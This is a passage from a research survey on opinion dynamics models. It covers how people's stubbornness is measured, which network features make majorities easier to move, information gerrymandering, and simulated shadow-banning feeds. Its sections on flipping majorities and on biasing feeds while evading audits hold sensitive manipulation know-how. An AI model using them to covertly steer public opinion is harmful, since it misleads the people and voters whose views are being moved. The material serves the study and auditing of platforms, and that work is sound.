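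People whose opinions had shaped earlier outcomes were also more stubborn. They gave themselves more weight on the next issue, and this effect grew over the session. According to the regression, someone who had 35% of the influence on the group's earlier opinions had a self-weight 0.05 higher after one issue, and 0.17 higher after 14, than someone who had an equal share of 25%. A θ measured in one group may therefore not apply to the same person in another.

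The obvious alternative to this model is that everyone moves to the average of the group's starting opinions. Friedkin and Johnsen (2011), in *Assessing the Model*, compared the two models in groups of two, three and four people. They also estimated each person's susceptibility from the data and checked it against the self-weight the person had reported. If everyone moved to the average, every discussion would end in agreement, but more than a third of the later discussions ended in disagreement.

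The model has since passed tests on other topics. Friedkin and co-authors asked groups to appraise images of nine animals and two nations, Russia and North Korea. The model predicts limits on where opinions can settle, and people's opinions rarely fell outside them. *How truth wins in opinion dynamics along issue sequences* applies the model to statements that are true or false, and reports that it helps explain when groups settle on the truth.

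### Estimates with a right answer

Psychologists have long studied how people revise an estimate after seeing someone else's. They measure the weight of advice, which is 0 if a person ignores the other estimate and 1 if they adopt it completely. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* (Vande Kerckhove, Martin and colleagues, 2016) summarizes this research. People usually end up between the two estimates but closer to their own, which is called egocentric discounting. How far they move depends on the adviser's apparent expertise, the difficulty of the task, and whether the person receiving the advice feels powerful or angry.

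Vande Kerckhove and colleagues ran an experiment with 861 online participants, who played in groups of six. In one game they estimated what percentage of a picture was a certain colour, and in another how many items a picture contained. They answered once alone and then twice more after seeing the rest of the group's answers. The model assumes that each person moves some fraction of the way to the group's average. For most people this fraction was below one half, and it was smaller in the second revision than in the first. The fraction did not correlate significantly with personality, education or gender.

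The researchers tested the model on games they had not used to fit it, and compared it with a baseline model in which nobody changes their answer. Using the same typical fractions for everyone reduced the prediction error by 31% in the colour game and 18% in the counting game. Fitting separate fractions to each person predicted better than the baseline only with data from more than five games per person.

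Even a perfect model would make errors, because people are inconsistent. In a control experiment, participants unknowingly saw the same picture twice, with the other answers at the same distances from their own, and often revised their estimates differently the two times. This inconsistency accounts for more than two thirds of the averaging model's error, so a more complicated model could not do much better on these tasks.

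The weight that people keep on their first answer in one revision can be higher than their θ, because someone who moves a quarter of the way towards the group today may move again tomorrow. In the colour game, the median distance from the group's average was 5.5 points at first, 4.2 after one revision and 3.5 after two. A Friedkin-Johnsen model in which everyone is equally stubborn reproduces these numbers with a θ of about 0.23, and predicts that the distance will settle at about 2.7. Because the published distances are rounded to one decimal place, any θ from 0.11 to 0.32 would fit.

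The same numbers fit people who have no attachment to their first answer but pay less attention to the group each time, like the readers in Hunter and Zaman's model. Such people might eventually adopt a persistent feed's opinion completely. If people are instead attached to their first answer, with a θ of 0.23 and a feed weight of 0.01, the feed's long-run share would be only about 4%. Three rounds are too few to distinguish the two cases, and Vande Kerckhove and colleagues call for an experiment with many more.

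Plain averaging also leaves out how sure people are. In *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation*, Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues (2013) showed 59 people another person's answer to each of 15 factual questions, along with that person's confidence. They used how people revised their answers to build a model in which a group can either converge or split.

The type of question matters too. In *Belief diffusion in social networks*, Girard, Pavlov and Wilson (2015) let people in a network revise their answers several times after seeing a summary of their neighbours' answers. Opinions developed very differently for logical and factual questions, although both kinds had right answers. A θ measured on one kind of question may therefore be wrong for another.

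### Political opinions

Many laboratory studies avoid politics. Vande Kerckhove and colleagues excluded political and religious questions because they paid participants for accuracy, which requires questions with correct answers.

Some of the best evidence on policy issues comes from Deliberative Polls, events where members of the public learn about an issue and discuss it in small groups. *Deliberative Distortions?* examines 2,601 group-issue pairs from 21 of these events. Opinions within groups became only slightly more alike, though they should have become clearly more alike if people strongly averaged one another's opinions.

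High stubbornness would explain this result, but new information could also have changed participants' minds a great deal in different directions. The result is therefore evidence against strong averaging on policy issues, but it doesn't provide a value for θ.

Differences in how far people move are also hard to interpret. *Enhancing the Cohesion and Influence of Minority Opinions Through Clustering* reports a network experiment with 16 groups, each divided into a majority and a minority. Over three rounds the two sides moved towards each other, and minority members generally moved further. This doesn't necessarily mean they were less stubborn, because how far people move also depends on their contacts' opinions. Suppose two people both start at 0.2 and have a θ of 0.6, with the remaining weight on their contacts. If the first person's contacts average 0.8 and the second's average 0.4, the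 first moves by 0.24 in one round and the second by 0.08.

### Several values of θ for the same opinions

Even if a researcher knows everyone's opinions before a discussion and after those opinions have settled, the data may fit almost any value of θ, because a person who updates slowly can reach the same final opinion as one who updates quickly.

The three-person network from the first section shows this. Person 1 starts at 0.1 and listens only to person 2, who starts at 0.2. With a θ of 0.2, person 1 gives a weight of 0.4 to person 2 and 0.4 to their own current opinion. If we halve everyone's stubbornness and the weights they give one another, and add what is left over to the weight on their own current opinion, everyone moves half as far in the first round, but their final opinions are the same as before.

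| Everyone's stubbornness, θ | Person 1's weight on person 2 | Person 1's weight on own current opinion | Person 1 after one round | Person 1 in the long run | Feed's long-run share if g = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.140 | 0.276 | 4.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.120 | 0.276 | 9.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.102 | 0.276 | 50% |

An analyst who combined these before-and-after data with a separate estimate of g could thus conclude that the feed's share was 5% or 50%.

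Ravazzi and colleagues show that the problem is general. It arises because the data contain no information about how often people interact, and it disappears only if the researcher knows θ or makes an assumption about the weight people give to their own current opinions. In their experiments, Friedkin and Johnsen assume that this weight equals θ, which would give person 1 a θ of 0.27.

The average of 0.64 from the student groups depends on the same assumption. Someone with that self-weight gives the rest of the group a combined weight of only 0.13 per round. If people instead gave no weight to their own current opinions, the same final opinions would imply a θ of 0.83.

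A feed's share can be easier to estimate than θ, because slower updating reduces θ and g by the same factor, leaving their ratio unchanged. A study that compared settled opinions under two feeds could estimate the share without knowing θ or g.

### Inferring who influences whom

Researchers can't ask millions of users to divide 100 units of influence, so they have to infer the influence matrix from opinions. This fails if everyone is fully stubborn, because nobody's opinion changes and every possible matrix fits the data. It also fails if nobody is stubborn, because everyone ends up with the same opinion, and infinitely many matrices lead to that result.

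In between, each topic people discuss gives one equation per person. If θ is known, and the researcher knows people's opinions on at least as many topics as there are people, the equations normally have one solution. For a platform with a million users, the researcher would need a million topics. Ravazzi and colleagues therefore assume that each person listens to only a few others. They look for the matrix with the fewest links that still fits the final opinions. That search is too slow for large networks, so they instead minimize the total size of the weights, which often gives the same answer.

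The number of topics that guarantees a correct reconstruction of the network depends heavily on stubbornness. If θ is the same for everyone, the number is proportional to (2 − θ)²/θ², which is 81 for a θ of 0.2 and about 39,600 for a θ of 0.01. The guarantee would require almost 500 times as many topics for the more open population, because people's final opinions there depend little on their initial ones. The method is therefore weakest for the populations that a feed could influence most. The number of topics also grows with the largest number of contacts anyone has, so networks with large hubs are harder to reconstruct, but it grows only with the logarithm of the population.

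Another approach uses many snapshots taken while people are still interacting. If i listens to j, j's opinion at one moment should help predict i's opinion a little later. Researchers can estimate the weights by comparing correlations between earlier and later opinions over different intervals, without seeing every round or every person. *Not Everyone Has a Voice, or an Ear, on Social Media* (2026) studies a version of the Friedkin-Johnsen model with people who post and people who observe. Individual opinions keep fluctuating, as they do in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, so one snapshot isn't enough. The averages of these fluctuating opinions follow the ordinary Friedkin-Johnsen equation.

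### Tests on surveys and platforms

*Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models* (Moor-Smith and Carpentras, 2026) examined whether four models could forecast public opinion. Two were the versions of bounded confidence from the first section, and two had more realistic psychological rules. The researchers fitted each model to early waves of the European Social Survey, which runs every two years, and then predicted each later wave from the one before it. They chose six series in which opinion had changed noticeably, including attitudes to immigration in the UK, satisfaction with democracy in Finland and religious belief in Portugal.

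Their score for a model was

V = 1 − (the model's error)/(the error from predicting no change)

A perfect model scores 1, and one that does no better than predicting no change scores 0. All four models scored around 0 on the real data. The fitting procedure had mostly chosen settings that stopped the simulated people from influencing one another. The procedure itself worked, since it usually recovered the right behaviour from artificial data made with the same models. The exception was one of the psychological models, which was so random that 72% of its reruns with the correct settings did worse than predicting no change.

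The survey questions different people in each wave, so this test can't show how any individual's opinion changes. It also didn't include the DeGroot or Friedkin-Johnsen models. Still, it is a reason to distrust forecasts of national opinion from bounded-confidence simulations, which the feed-control literature often uses. The frozen models don't show that people are stubborn, because a model that includes only social influence can't represent a recession or a scandal.

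Studies of platform data can follow individuals. *Voter model can accurately predict individual opinions in online populations* (2025) simulates users who copy one another's opinions. Each user's most frequent opinion in the simulation matched their observed opinion in 92.5% of cases. But people tend to be connected to others who already agree with them, so a model of copying could often match their opinions even if they had never influenced one another. Predicting which users will change their minds would be a better test.

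*D-MODD* (2026) measures how likely users of a large online network are to switch to another opinion, given the one they hold now, and builds a model from these probabilities. The probabilities can help check whether people in a simulation change their opinions too fast. On their own, though, they aren't enough to tell whether a user who keeps the same opinion is stubborn or merely surrounded by people who agree.

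*A Social Dynamical System for Twitter Analysis* (2025) forecasts users' future opinions with a more flexible method that learns the updating rule from the data. It criticizes earlier work, including a framework by Kozitsin, for making strong assumptions about that rule. A learned rule may predict better, but it does not necessarily contain a quantity corresponding to θ.

### Why platform data can mislead

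Friends often change their minds in the same direction without influencing each other. They may have become friends because they were alike, or they may have read the same news. *On the Impact of Social Cost in Opinion Dynamics* assumes that a user who endorses an article after a friend has done so was influenced by that friend. This treats shared taste as influence, so people look less stubborn than they are.

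Random assignment solves this problem. Ryan (2010), in *An Experimental Study of Persuasive Social Communication*, placed people in communication networks instead of letting them choose their contacts, so that similarity between contacts could not be mistaken for influence. But such experiments are much smaller than platforms, and the contacts are usually strangers.

*Why Your Friends May Be More Susceptible to Influence Than You Are*, Cohen's article for the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, describes research by Luca Luceri's team on who adopts behaviour from others online. Susceptible users clustered together, and users' friends were on average more susceptible than the users themselves. If this pattern reflects real influence, it would matter for control, because the average θ would be a poor guide, as it was for the divided population in the previous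 section. But shared taste could produce a similar pattern if groups of similar users share the same things independently.

Measurement is also difficult because platforms record what people express, not what they privately think. The Twitter forecasting study had to estimate opinions from the text of posts and had no true values to check its estimates against. Some users exaggerate for their audience, and others stop posting when they feel outnumbered. A feed that made people on one side stop posting could therefore appear to have changed their minds.

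Researchers sometimes use the model to fill in missing opinions. Friedkin, in *Social Influence Network Theory*, describes a survey of 267 people, in five groups, who were involved in school-board policy. It asked whether schools with weaker results should get more money per student. Friedkin had only the members' current opinions, so he used the model to estimate the starting opinions of the most influential members. In one group, reversing a single administrator's estimated starting position cut support for equal funding from 61% to 6%. The example shows how much one person can matter in the model, but it can't test the model, because the starting opinions came from the model's own equations.

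Even a direct survey may not reveal the opinion people return to. Proskurnikov and Tempo note that this opinion can differ from people's initial one and may come from the media. If users have followed a platform for years, their answers on the first day of a study already reflect what its feed showed them earlier. Their apparent stubbornness may therefore partly be a lasting effect of past ranking.

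### Values to use in an estimate

No single range of θ is defensible because the measured values come from different tasks, depend on different assumptions and refer to rounds of unknown length.

| Kind of issue | Evidence | What it implies about θ |
|---|---|---|
| Risky choices without a right answer | Friedkin and colleagues' student groups | 0.64 if θ equals self-weight, 0.83 if people give no weight to their current opinions |
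| Visual estimates with a right answer | Vande Kerckhove and colleagues' colour game | 0.11 to 0.32, or 0 if people just pay less attention over time |
| Policy issues | *Deliberative Distortions?* | No value, but strong averaging is unlikely |
| Opinions expressed on platforms | Fits to users' posts and endorsements | No reliable value |

One of the values in the first two rows comes from what people said about influence and the other from how far they moved, so the rows don't show that people hold on to their attitudes to risk about three times as strongly as their estimates of colour. For a political opinion on a platform, an analyst should calculate the result for values of θ from near zero to about 0.8 and report how much the result changes. Choosing 0.2 because it is common in simulations would give a false impression of precision.

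The most direct way to narrow this range would be to change a whole community's feed, restore the old one and measure how fast opinions return. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, if everyone is equally stubborn and saw the same added posts, the remaining effect shrinks by a fraction θ in every round. It would halve in about three rounds with a θ of 0.2, but in 69 rounds with a θ of 0.01. Researchers would measure the return in days, so they would get a θ per day, which they could compare with a g per day. Changing the feeds of only a few scattered users wouldn't work as well, because their contacts, who never saw the new feed, would also pull them back and make them seem more stubborn than they are.

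## Network features that make a majority easier to move

On a real platform, who listens to whom strongly affects the feed's share of the final opinion, because people differ in stubbornness and see different posts. If everyone were equally stubborn and saw the same added posts, the network would have no effect on that share.

Li, Chen and Zhao (2023), in *Opinion Control under Adversarial Network Perturbation*, derive an approximation that combines several of the relevant features. Someone pushes one account's posts to selected users, and opinions follow the Friedkin-Johnsen model. For a small push to a single user v, their formula implies that the sum of everyone's long-run opinions changes by about

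p × L_v × (1 − θ_v) × (y − m_v)

Here p is the share of v's attention to others that the pushed posts take up, y is the opinion in those posts, and m_v is the average opinion that v already sees. L_v is v's leverage, or how much the sum of all long-run opinions rises for each unit that v is pushed up in every round. Because the factors multiply, a push has little effect on an influential user who is very stubborn or whose contacts already agree with the posts. The formula describes the sum of opinions, so it leaves out how many people are close to changing sides, which matters for a majority.

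### Concentrated influence

When many people start with independent, imperfect estimates of a fact, averaging can cancel their errors. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, proved that under the DeGroot model, the consensus approaches the truth as the population grows if and only if the influence of the most influential person shrinks to zero. Influence here means the weight of a person's starting opinion in the consensus, which French called social power. If one person keeps 10% of the influence however large the population becomes, a tenth of that person's error remains in the consensus. An outsider who changed that person's starting opinion by 0.5 would move the consensus by 0.05.

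If links run both ways and people give equal weight to everyone they see, checking the condition only requires counting links. An extended abstract by Jackson and Golub shows that the largest number of links any one person has, divided by the sum of everyone's links, must shrink to zero as the network grows. In the three-person network from the first section, people have 2, 3 and 2 links, counting each person's link to themselves, so their weights are 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. In a star, the hub's share stays above a third no matter how many followers join. The crowd's errors also never fully cancel if a group of fixed size keeps a minimum share of everyone else's attention, directly or through others. A few news outlets that everybody's contacts repeat could be such a group.

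In a crowd that meets the condition, changing one person's opinion has little effect on the consensus, but a feed that reaches everyone can still move it. If the feed raises every starting opinion by 0.05, the consensus rises by 0.05 in any network, because shifts in the same direction don't cancel.

A star of 100 people shows how much concentration can matter to a feed with a limited budget. The 99 followers see only the hub, the hub gives them all equal weight, and nobody gives any weight to their own current opinion. Everyone starts at 0 with a stubbornness of 0.2, and the feed adds posts at 1.0. If the hub alone sees these posts, with a feed weight of 0.1, the long-run opinions of the hub (h) and of each follower (f) satisfy

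h = 0.1 + 0.7f and f = 0.8h

which gives h ≈ 0.23 and f ≈ 0.18. The average is therefore about 0.18, and nearly all of the shift is spillover, since 99 people never see the posts. Spreading the same total weight evenly, at 0.001 per person, moves the average by only about 0.005.

The last column of the table gives the result if everyone starts at 0.45 instead, slightly on the "no" side.

| Who sees the added posts | Hub's stubbornness | Shift in the average from 0 | Average after starting at 0.45 |
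|---|---|---|---|
| Hub only, g = 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.550 |
| Hub only, g = 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.498 |
| One follower, g = 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.003 | 0.452 |
| Everyone, g = 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.453 |

Only the first option wins the vote. A more stubborn hub halves the effect and leaves the followers just short of the midpoint, so an estimate for such a network depends heavily on one person's θ. Full control of this star would require 98 driver nodes, one fewer than if the hub ignored its followers. In a group of 100 where everyone gives everyone equal weight, pushing one person with a feed weight of 0.1 moves the average by 0.005, the same as spreading that weight evenly.

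The advantage of concentrating on the hub depends on how influence is limited. If each user's feed weight is capped at 0.001, the optimizer does best by giving everyone that weight, and the hub's feed accounts for a little under half of the effect. Concentrating influence therefore matters most for outsiders who can reach few people, and for platforms that limit the total change to their feeds but not the change for each user.

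Star networks were also vulnerable in *Fake News in Social Networks* (2017), which simulated agents that learned by trial and error how much to trust their own information and their neighbours. An attacker did the most damage by manipulating the central agent, and a very centralized network was easier to manipulate than a decentralized one.

However, influential people distort the outcome only if they also hold unusual opinions. *Strategic Opinion Manipulation in Multiplex Networks* (2026) models people who exaggerate their opinions to shift a consensus that a platform is trying to measure. The people who can exaggerate most effectively gain extra weight, but if their opinions are typical, their exaggerations cancel out and the platform still finds the honest consensus. An analyst should therefore examine the opinions of a network's best-connected people as well as their follower counts.

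The most central people are not always the best ones to reach. *Coarse targeting in social networks* (Li and Solimine, 2025) models a planner who wants to move every opinion toward a target quickly. The planner sends everyone the same message but chooses how much of it each person sees. If everybody ranks the same leaders in the same order, the best exposure matches how much others listen to each person. In other networks, it also depends on where disagreement persists. The paper applies the model to Facebook friendships between US states and survey data on opinions about climate change. California and Texas are similarly central, but the planner shows the message to Texas more and to California less than their centrality would suggest. States with more extreme opinions, such as Utah and Idaho, receive less exposure. The best targets tend to be moderate and well connected to pockets of disagreement.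 Each node in this example is a whole state, so the results illustrate the mechanism but can't predict how individual users would respond.

### Gaps between communities

In Gaitonde, Kleinberg and Tardos (2020), *Adversarial Perturbations of Opinion Dynamics in Networks*, an attacker wants discord instead of a particular opinion. Everyone starts in agreement. The attacker changes people's starting opinions, subject to a limit of R² on the sum of the squared changes, and the Friedkin-Johnsen model then smooths the opinions out. The paper adds two measures of the damage: polarization, which is how far opinions spread around their average, and disagreement, which is the squared difference across each link, added over all links. The most damage the attacker can do is

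R²/(1 + λ₂)

where λ₂ is a number calculated from the network's links. It is small if the network divides into two large groups with few links between them.

For example, suppose 100 people each give a weight of 1 to their starting opinion and a total of 10 to their contacts. If everyone is linked equally to everyone else, λ₂ is about 10.1 and the maximum damage is 0.09R². If the same people form two groups of 50, and each gives only 0.1 of the 10 to the other group, λ₂ falls to 0.2 and the maximum rises to 0.83R², about nine times as much. The attacker does this damage by pushing the two groups in opposite directions, since the weak links between them do little to pull them back together. Gaitonde and colleagues prove that, for a given total link weight, the evenly connected network is the hardest to disrupt.

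An attacker can do more damage if people form opinions in one network and argue in another. For example, a platform might connect people mainly with strangers who share their views, while they argue mostly with neighbours and colleagues offline. Gaitonde and colleagues show that an attacker gains power if some group is much better connected to the rest of the population in one network than in the other. They also find rare cases in which two different networks reduce the attacker's power.

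A network that is easy to divide isn't necessarily easy to move toward one opinion, because pushing two groups apart leaves their average unchanged. *Adversarial attacks on voter model dynamics in complex networks* (2021) studies an attacker who wants everyone to adopt one opinion and changes the weights of existing links by tiny amounts. When opinions are evenly split, each person normally has a 50% chance of switching, and the attack shifts this chance slightly in the attacker's favour. Larger and denser networks were more vulnerable. When people copy their neighbours at random, a large population takes longer to reach agreement, so a small, constant bias has more time to take effect. Dense connections can therefore protect a population against division while making it easier to move in one direction.

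Separate communities have mixed effects on attempts to change a majority. Biondi and colleagues simulated 100 people in two communities, with 20% of them on the optimizer's side, and let the optimizer add links. When these supporters all belonged to one community, the median opinion started further from the target than when they were scattered, because their influence stayed inside that community. But adding links then moved the median more towards the target, probably because the links exposed the other community to a consistent block of supporters. The median reached the target in only one of the four set-ups, and only with the largest number of added links tested.

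Clusters can also help new behaviour spread. *Enhancing the Cohesion and Influence of Minority Opinions Through Clustering* describes an experiment by Centola in online health communities, in which behaviour that needs social reinforcement spread better in clustered networks than in random ones. In a cluster, people hear about the same behaviour from several contacts. The averaging models don't include this effect because they give two contacts with the same opinion no more influence than one contact with their combined weight.

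### Information gerrymandering

Electoral gerrymandering means drawing districts so that one party wins many seats narrowly while the other wastes votes on a few large victories. Stewart, Mosleh and colleagues (2019) show in *Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions* that a party can waste influence in a social network in the same way. A party gains most when it is just visible enough to persuade many people, rather than highly visible to people who already agree.

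The effect can be large even if everyone has the same reach. Suppose that 24 people belong to two parties of 12, Yellow and Purple. Each person sees a poll of six other people's voting intentions, and each person appears in six polls. Each party therefore makes 72 appearances across the 24 polls. If 18 polls each show four Yellow voters and two Purple voters, and the other six show only Purple voters, Yellow has the majority in three quarters of the polls. This happens because half of Purple's appearances are concentrated in six polls.

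Stewart and colleagues tested the idea on 2,520 people recruited online in March 2018. Each game had 24 players in two equal parties and lasted four minutes, during which players could change their voting intention as their polls updated. Players earned 2 units if their own party got more than 60% of the final vote, 0.5 if the other party did, and nothing if neither did. They therefore had a reason to vote for the other party when their own seemed to be losing.

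| Network | Average vote share, with 95% interval | Games in which a party passed 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced polls | 48% (42–54%) | 55% |
| Influence arranged to favour one party | 57% (53–60%) | 45% |
| Six bots placed to favour one party | 53% (51–55%) | 18% |
| Both parties see mostly their own side | 51% (47–55%) | 15% |
| Bots placed equally for both parties | 50% (49–51%) | 0% |

The second and third rows show the favoured party's vote share. The arranged network raised this share to about seven points above half, and the party won significantly more games than its opponent. The bots, which always voted for their own party, raised its share by about three points, but the increase in wins was not statistically significant. With either method, neither party gained when both used it, and the group reached a decision less often.

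This evidence is unusually direct because the researchers changed only who saw whom and assigned people to positions at random. But it comes from a game with invented parties, in which players earned nothing if they failed to agree. People with real political convictions may be less willing to switch. The bots made up a quarter of the players, a far larger share than most campaigns could expect to control. *Enhancing the Cohesion and Influence of Minority Opinions Through Clustering* cites a similar figure from another of Centola's experiments, in which a committed minority of about 20% could overturn the names that groups of 20 to 30 people had agreed on for an image.

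The only evidence for larger populations comes from simulations. Stewart and colleagues fitted a model of voting behaviour to the balanced games and ran it on 100,000 networks that included hubs. In the simulations, gerrymandering shifted the vote by up to 40% between parties of equal size, and sometimes gave a party a majority of votes even when its opponent had twice as many members. The model somewhat overestimated the effects in the experiment, predicting vote shares of 60% and 56% where the favoured parties got 57% and 53%.

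The researchers also found uneven patterns of influence in real data. These patterns favoured Republicans among political blogs in 2004 and in Twitter mentions in 2010, and Democrats in news reading in 2016. They were uneven enough to shift votes by more than 10% in the model, but they don't show that any real votes changed.

A feed could produce such a pattern by choosing which followers see each post, without adding any content. Every account could keep the same total number of views, so an audit comparing the two parties' reach would find nothing wrong. Detecting the pattern requires data on the mix of opinions each user sees.

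### Access to people who resist influence

*When is Society Susceptible to Manipulation?* (Mostagir, Ozdaglar and Siderius, 2021) models people who learn about a fact from their own observations and from one another, while a firm or government tries to lead them to a choice that serves its own interests. In some networks, the manipulator succeeds by exploiting the same exchange of information that normally corrects individual errors. The paper also derives conditions under which a network can't be manipulated. Golub and Jackson's condition doesn't guarantee that a population is safe from manipulation, because it assumes that nobody is feeding people misleading information while they learn.

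*Social Inequality and the Spread of Misinformation* (Mostagir and Siderius, 2021) assumes that some people already know the truth and that privileged communities, but not marginalized ones, have free access to them. It finds that this inequality affects the spread of misinformation in complicated ways.

In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, informed people who never change their minds limit a feed's influence in the same way as other fully stubborn users. Suppose two communities of equal size have no stubbornness of their own, give a feed a weight of 0.01, and give a tenth of their contact weight to each other. If everyone also gives a weight of 0.05 to informed people, the feed's long-run share is 16.7% in both communities. If only the first community has access to informed people, the feed's share rises to 34% in the second community and to 27% in the first, because the first still listens to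 its less informed neighbours.

### People close to the threshold

A majority changes when enough people cross the midpoint of 0.5, so the number of people close to it can matter more than the average opinion. Suppose a user with a stubbornness of 0.2 starts at 0.45 and follows four accounts that also average 0.45. If the accounts' opinions don't change, adding one account at 0.9 raises the average the user sees to 0.54 and the user's own long-run opinion to 0.52. The same link would move a user at 0.2 to only 0.31 if their four contacts were also at 0.2. A user at 0.45 who already followed 20 accounts with that same average would also stay below the midpoint, because the new account would get less than 5% of their attention.

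A majority can be easy to flip even when the median opinion is far from the midpoint. Ristache and colleagues calculated long-run opinions in several real networks of users who discussed a controversial topic. In one network, where the topic was a ban on beef, the median was 0.09 but the average was 0.49. A gap like this can happen when the population divides into two camps of nearly equal size. If 51 people are close to 0 and 49 are close to 1, the median is close to 0, but it jumps to nearly 1 if two people change sides. Ristache and colleagues found that changing the stubbornness of a small percentage of users was enough to flip the majority in many of their networks.

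In the artificial networks, stars and networks with communities needed the fewest changes to people's stubbornness when the method chose specific people. Random trees needed many, because the few central people often held the wrong opinion and the method could change their stubbornness but not their starting opinion. When the method could instead make partial changes to anyone's stubbornness, it needed a smaller total change, and the shape of the network mattered less. A feed has little direct control over stubbornness, so these results help identify fragile majorities but don't measure what a feed could do to them.

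Biondi and colleagues study an optimizer that adds links so that users follow accounts favouring its side, which is closer to how a platform's recommendations work. With every user's stubbornness set to 0.2, the optimizer reversed the majority in all three real networks they tested.

| Network | Users or blogs | Existing links | Links added to flip the majority | Added links per user or blog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
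| Reddit | 553 | 17,938 | about 5% | 1.6 |
| Political blogs | 1,224 | 19,184 | about 11% | 1.7 |
| Twitter | 548 | 7,276 | about 27% | 3.6 |

Reddit needed few links mainly because its median was already close to the midpoint. Most methods hardly moved the political blogs, which form two separate ideological camps, and the 11% figure comes from one method. No method tested flipped that network by changing the stubbornness of individual blogs, probably because this, unlike adding links between the camps, does little to carry opinions from one camp to the other.

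In a small friendship network, no method reached the target when the optimizer's supporters were scattered at random. On Twitter, about a quarter of the users supported the optimizer, and these supporters tended to be central. When central users were the most open, no method succeeded, because the majority pulled the supporters towards its own opinion. When central users were the most stubborn, several methods succeeded with fewer links than before. Stubborn hubs therefore make the optimizer's task easier if they already support it, but harder if their opinion has to be changed, as in the star.

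The percentages may be too high because no known method can efficiently find the best set of links in every large network (the problem is NP-hard), and a better choice might need fewer links. But they are probably too low, because Biondi and colleagues assume that users accept every suggested link. If users accepted one suggestion in ten, the optimizer would have to make about 16 suggestions per user on Reddit and 36 on Twitter, even if the accepted links were as useful as the rest. Users may be particularly reluctant to follow the suggested accounts, since these often disagree with what they currently see.

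A feed can show posts from accounts that users don't follow, so it doesn't need users to accept a new account. But the simulation gives a new account as much weight as each account the user already follows. To have the same effect, an unfamiliar account's posts would have to appear regularly and be as persuasive as those from familiar accounts.

### When the network outweighs the platform

The network can also counteract the platform's influence. *Ergodic and Metastable Behavior of Stochastic Popularity Dynamics in Social Networks* (Ravazzi, Frasca and Cocca, 2026) models how channels, such as those on YouTube, compete for attention. In its main example, 60% of a user's attention to a channel depends on whether the user's contacts engage with it, and 40% on how much the platform shows it. If quality plays no part, one channel eventually gets all the attention.

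The example has 500 users in two communities. Members of the first give 8% of their social weight to the second, while members of the second give 42% to the first. Support in the first community therefore counts for 84% of a channel's network-weighted support, regardless of the community's size. Two of the five channels start with their support in opposite communities, and the platform adjusts exposure to compensate for the network's bias between them. As the first community grows, the platform needs a stronger adjustment to change which of these two channels is more likely to win, and beyond a certain size even the strongest adjustment allowed is not enough.

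This limit depends partly on the platform's rule. The platform adjusts exposure in proportion to the difference between the first community's share of users and 84%, so the adjustment shrinks to zero as the share approaches 84%, whatever its strength setting. If the platform instead gave all its exposure to one channel, that channel would win in this model, because the others would keep at most 60% of their attention each round and would die out. A real platform may be unable to shift exposure that far if users leave when their feeds change too much.

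The table lists how each feature affects a feed that wants to change a majority, and how good the evidence is.

| Feature | Effect on the majority | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A few people have much of the influence | Easier to move if the feed can focus on them and they are open | Strong in theory and simulations, but not tested on people |
| Influential people are very stubborn | Harder to move if they oppose the feed's goal, easier if they share it | Moderate, from calculations and simulations |
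| Few links between communities | Easier to divide, but mixed effects on winning a majority | Proof for division, a few simulations for majorities |
| One side's influence is better distributed | Easier to move towards that side | Strongest, from a randomized experiment, but in a game with invented parties |
| Little contact with informed people | Easier to move, including in neighbouring communities | Theory only |
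| Narrow majority, or many people near the midpoint | Easier to move | Moderate, from simulations on real networks with assumed stubbornness |
| Users' contacts have more weight than the feed | Harder to move with limited changes to the feed | Weak, from one model of attention instead of opinion |

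## Simulations of a feed with an opinion goal

A network's features suggest where a feed could gain influence. To estimate how much it would gain by exploiting them every day for months, researchers simulate a feed that has an opinion goal and controls which posts each user sees.

### Hiding posts for a simulated year

In *Shaping opinions in social networks with shadow banning*, Chen and Zaman (2024) simulated a feed with an opinion goal on two Twitter networks. Shadow banning means showing a user's posts to fewer people without telling the user. The feed could hide posts but couldn't add any.

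The first network consists of people who tweeted about the second Clinton–Trump debate in 2016, and the second of people who tweeted about the Gilets Jaunes protests in France in early 2019. A neural network rated the tweets from 0 to 1, and each user's starting opinion is the average rating of their tweets. Chen and Zaman sampled 30,000 users from each network, half of them with starting opinions above the midpoint. The first sample contains about 840,000 follower links and the second about 1.08 million.

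Opinions change by bounded confidence. A post within ε of its reader's opinion moves the reader by

ω × (author's opinion − reader's opinion)

Chen and Zaman set ω to 0.003 and ε to 0.1. They chose these low values so that opinions would change slowly and opposing camps would persist, as they do on real platforms. With this ω, a reader would need about 230 posts from an account with a fixed opinion to move halfway to that opinion. This ω is lower than persuasion experiments imply, because users scroll past many posts.

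The feed updates its choices once a day:

1. For each link, it calculates how the author's posts would affect its goal. If the goal is a higher average, posts do harm when the author's opinion is lower than the reader's.
2. It hides the posts on the most harmful links until it reaches its limit.
3. Opinions change, and the feed repeats the calculation the next day.

The feed can reduce visibility by at most 5% on average across all links, with no limit for any single link, so it can completely silence up to 5% of the links. Chen and Zaman compared the results at day 365 with those of a simulation in which the feed hid nothing.

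| Goal | US election | Gilets Jaunes |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the average | Average 9% higher | Average 12% higher |
| Bring opinions together | Variance 7% lower | Variance 23% lower |
| Drive opinions apart | Variance 40% higher | Variance 60% higher |

These changes are relative, so if the average would otherwise have been near 0.5, increases of 9% and 12% amount to about 0.045 and 0.06 on the opinion scale. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the standard deviation fell by about 4% and 12% in the second row and rose by about 18% and 26% in the third.

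In the US network, the opinion at the 75th percentile rose from 0.65 to 0.75, and a new cluster formed around 0.8. Much of the gain therefore came from people already above the midpoint, and their shift wouldn't change a vote. In the French network, the feed produced nearly the same distribution whether its goal was to raise the average or to drive opinions apart, and the median rose only slightly.

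The feed plans only one day ahead, because planning a whole year for every link would take too much computation. Planning further ahead might achieve more in the same model. A policy that pushes opinion in one direction may appear neutral in an audit that only counts how many accounts on each side lose visibility.

### How the settings affect the result

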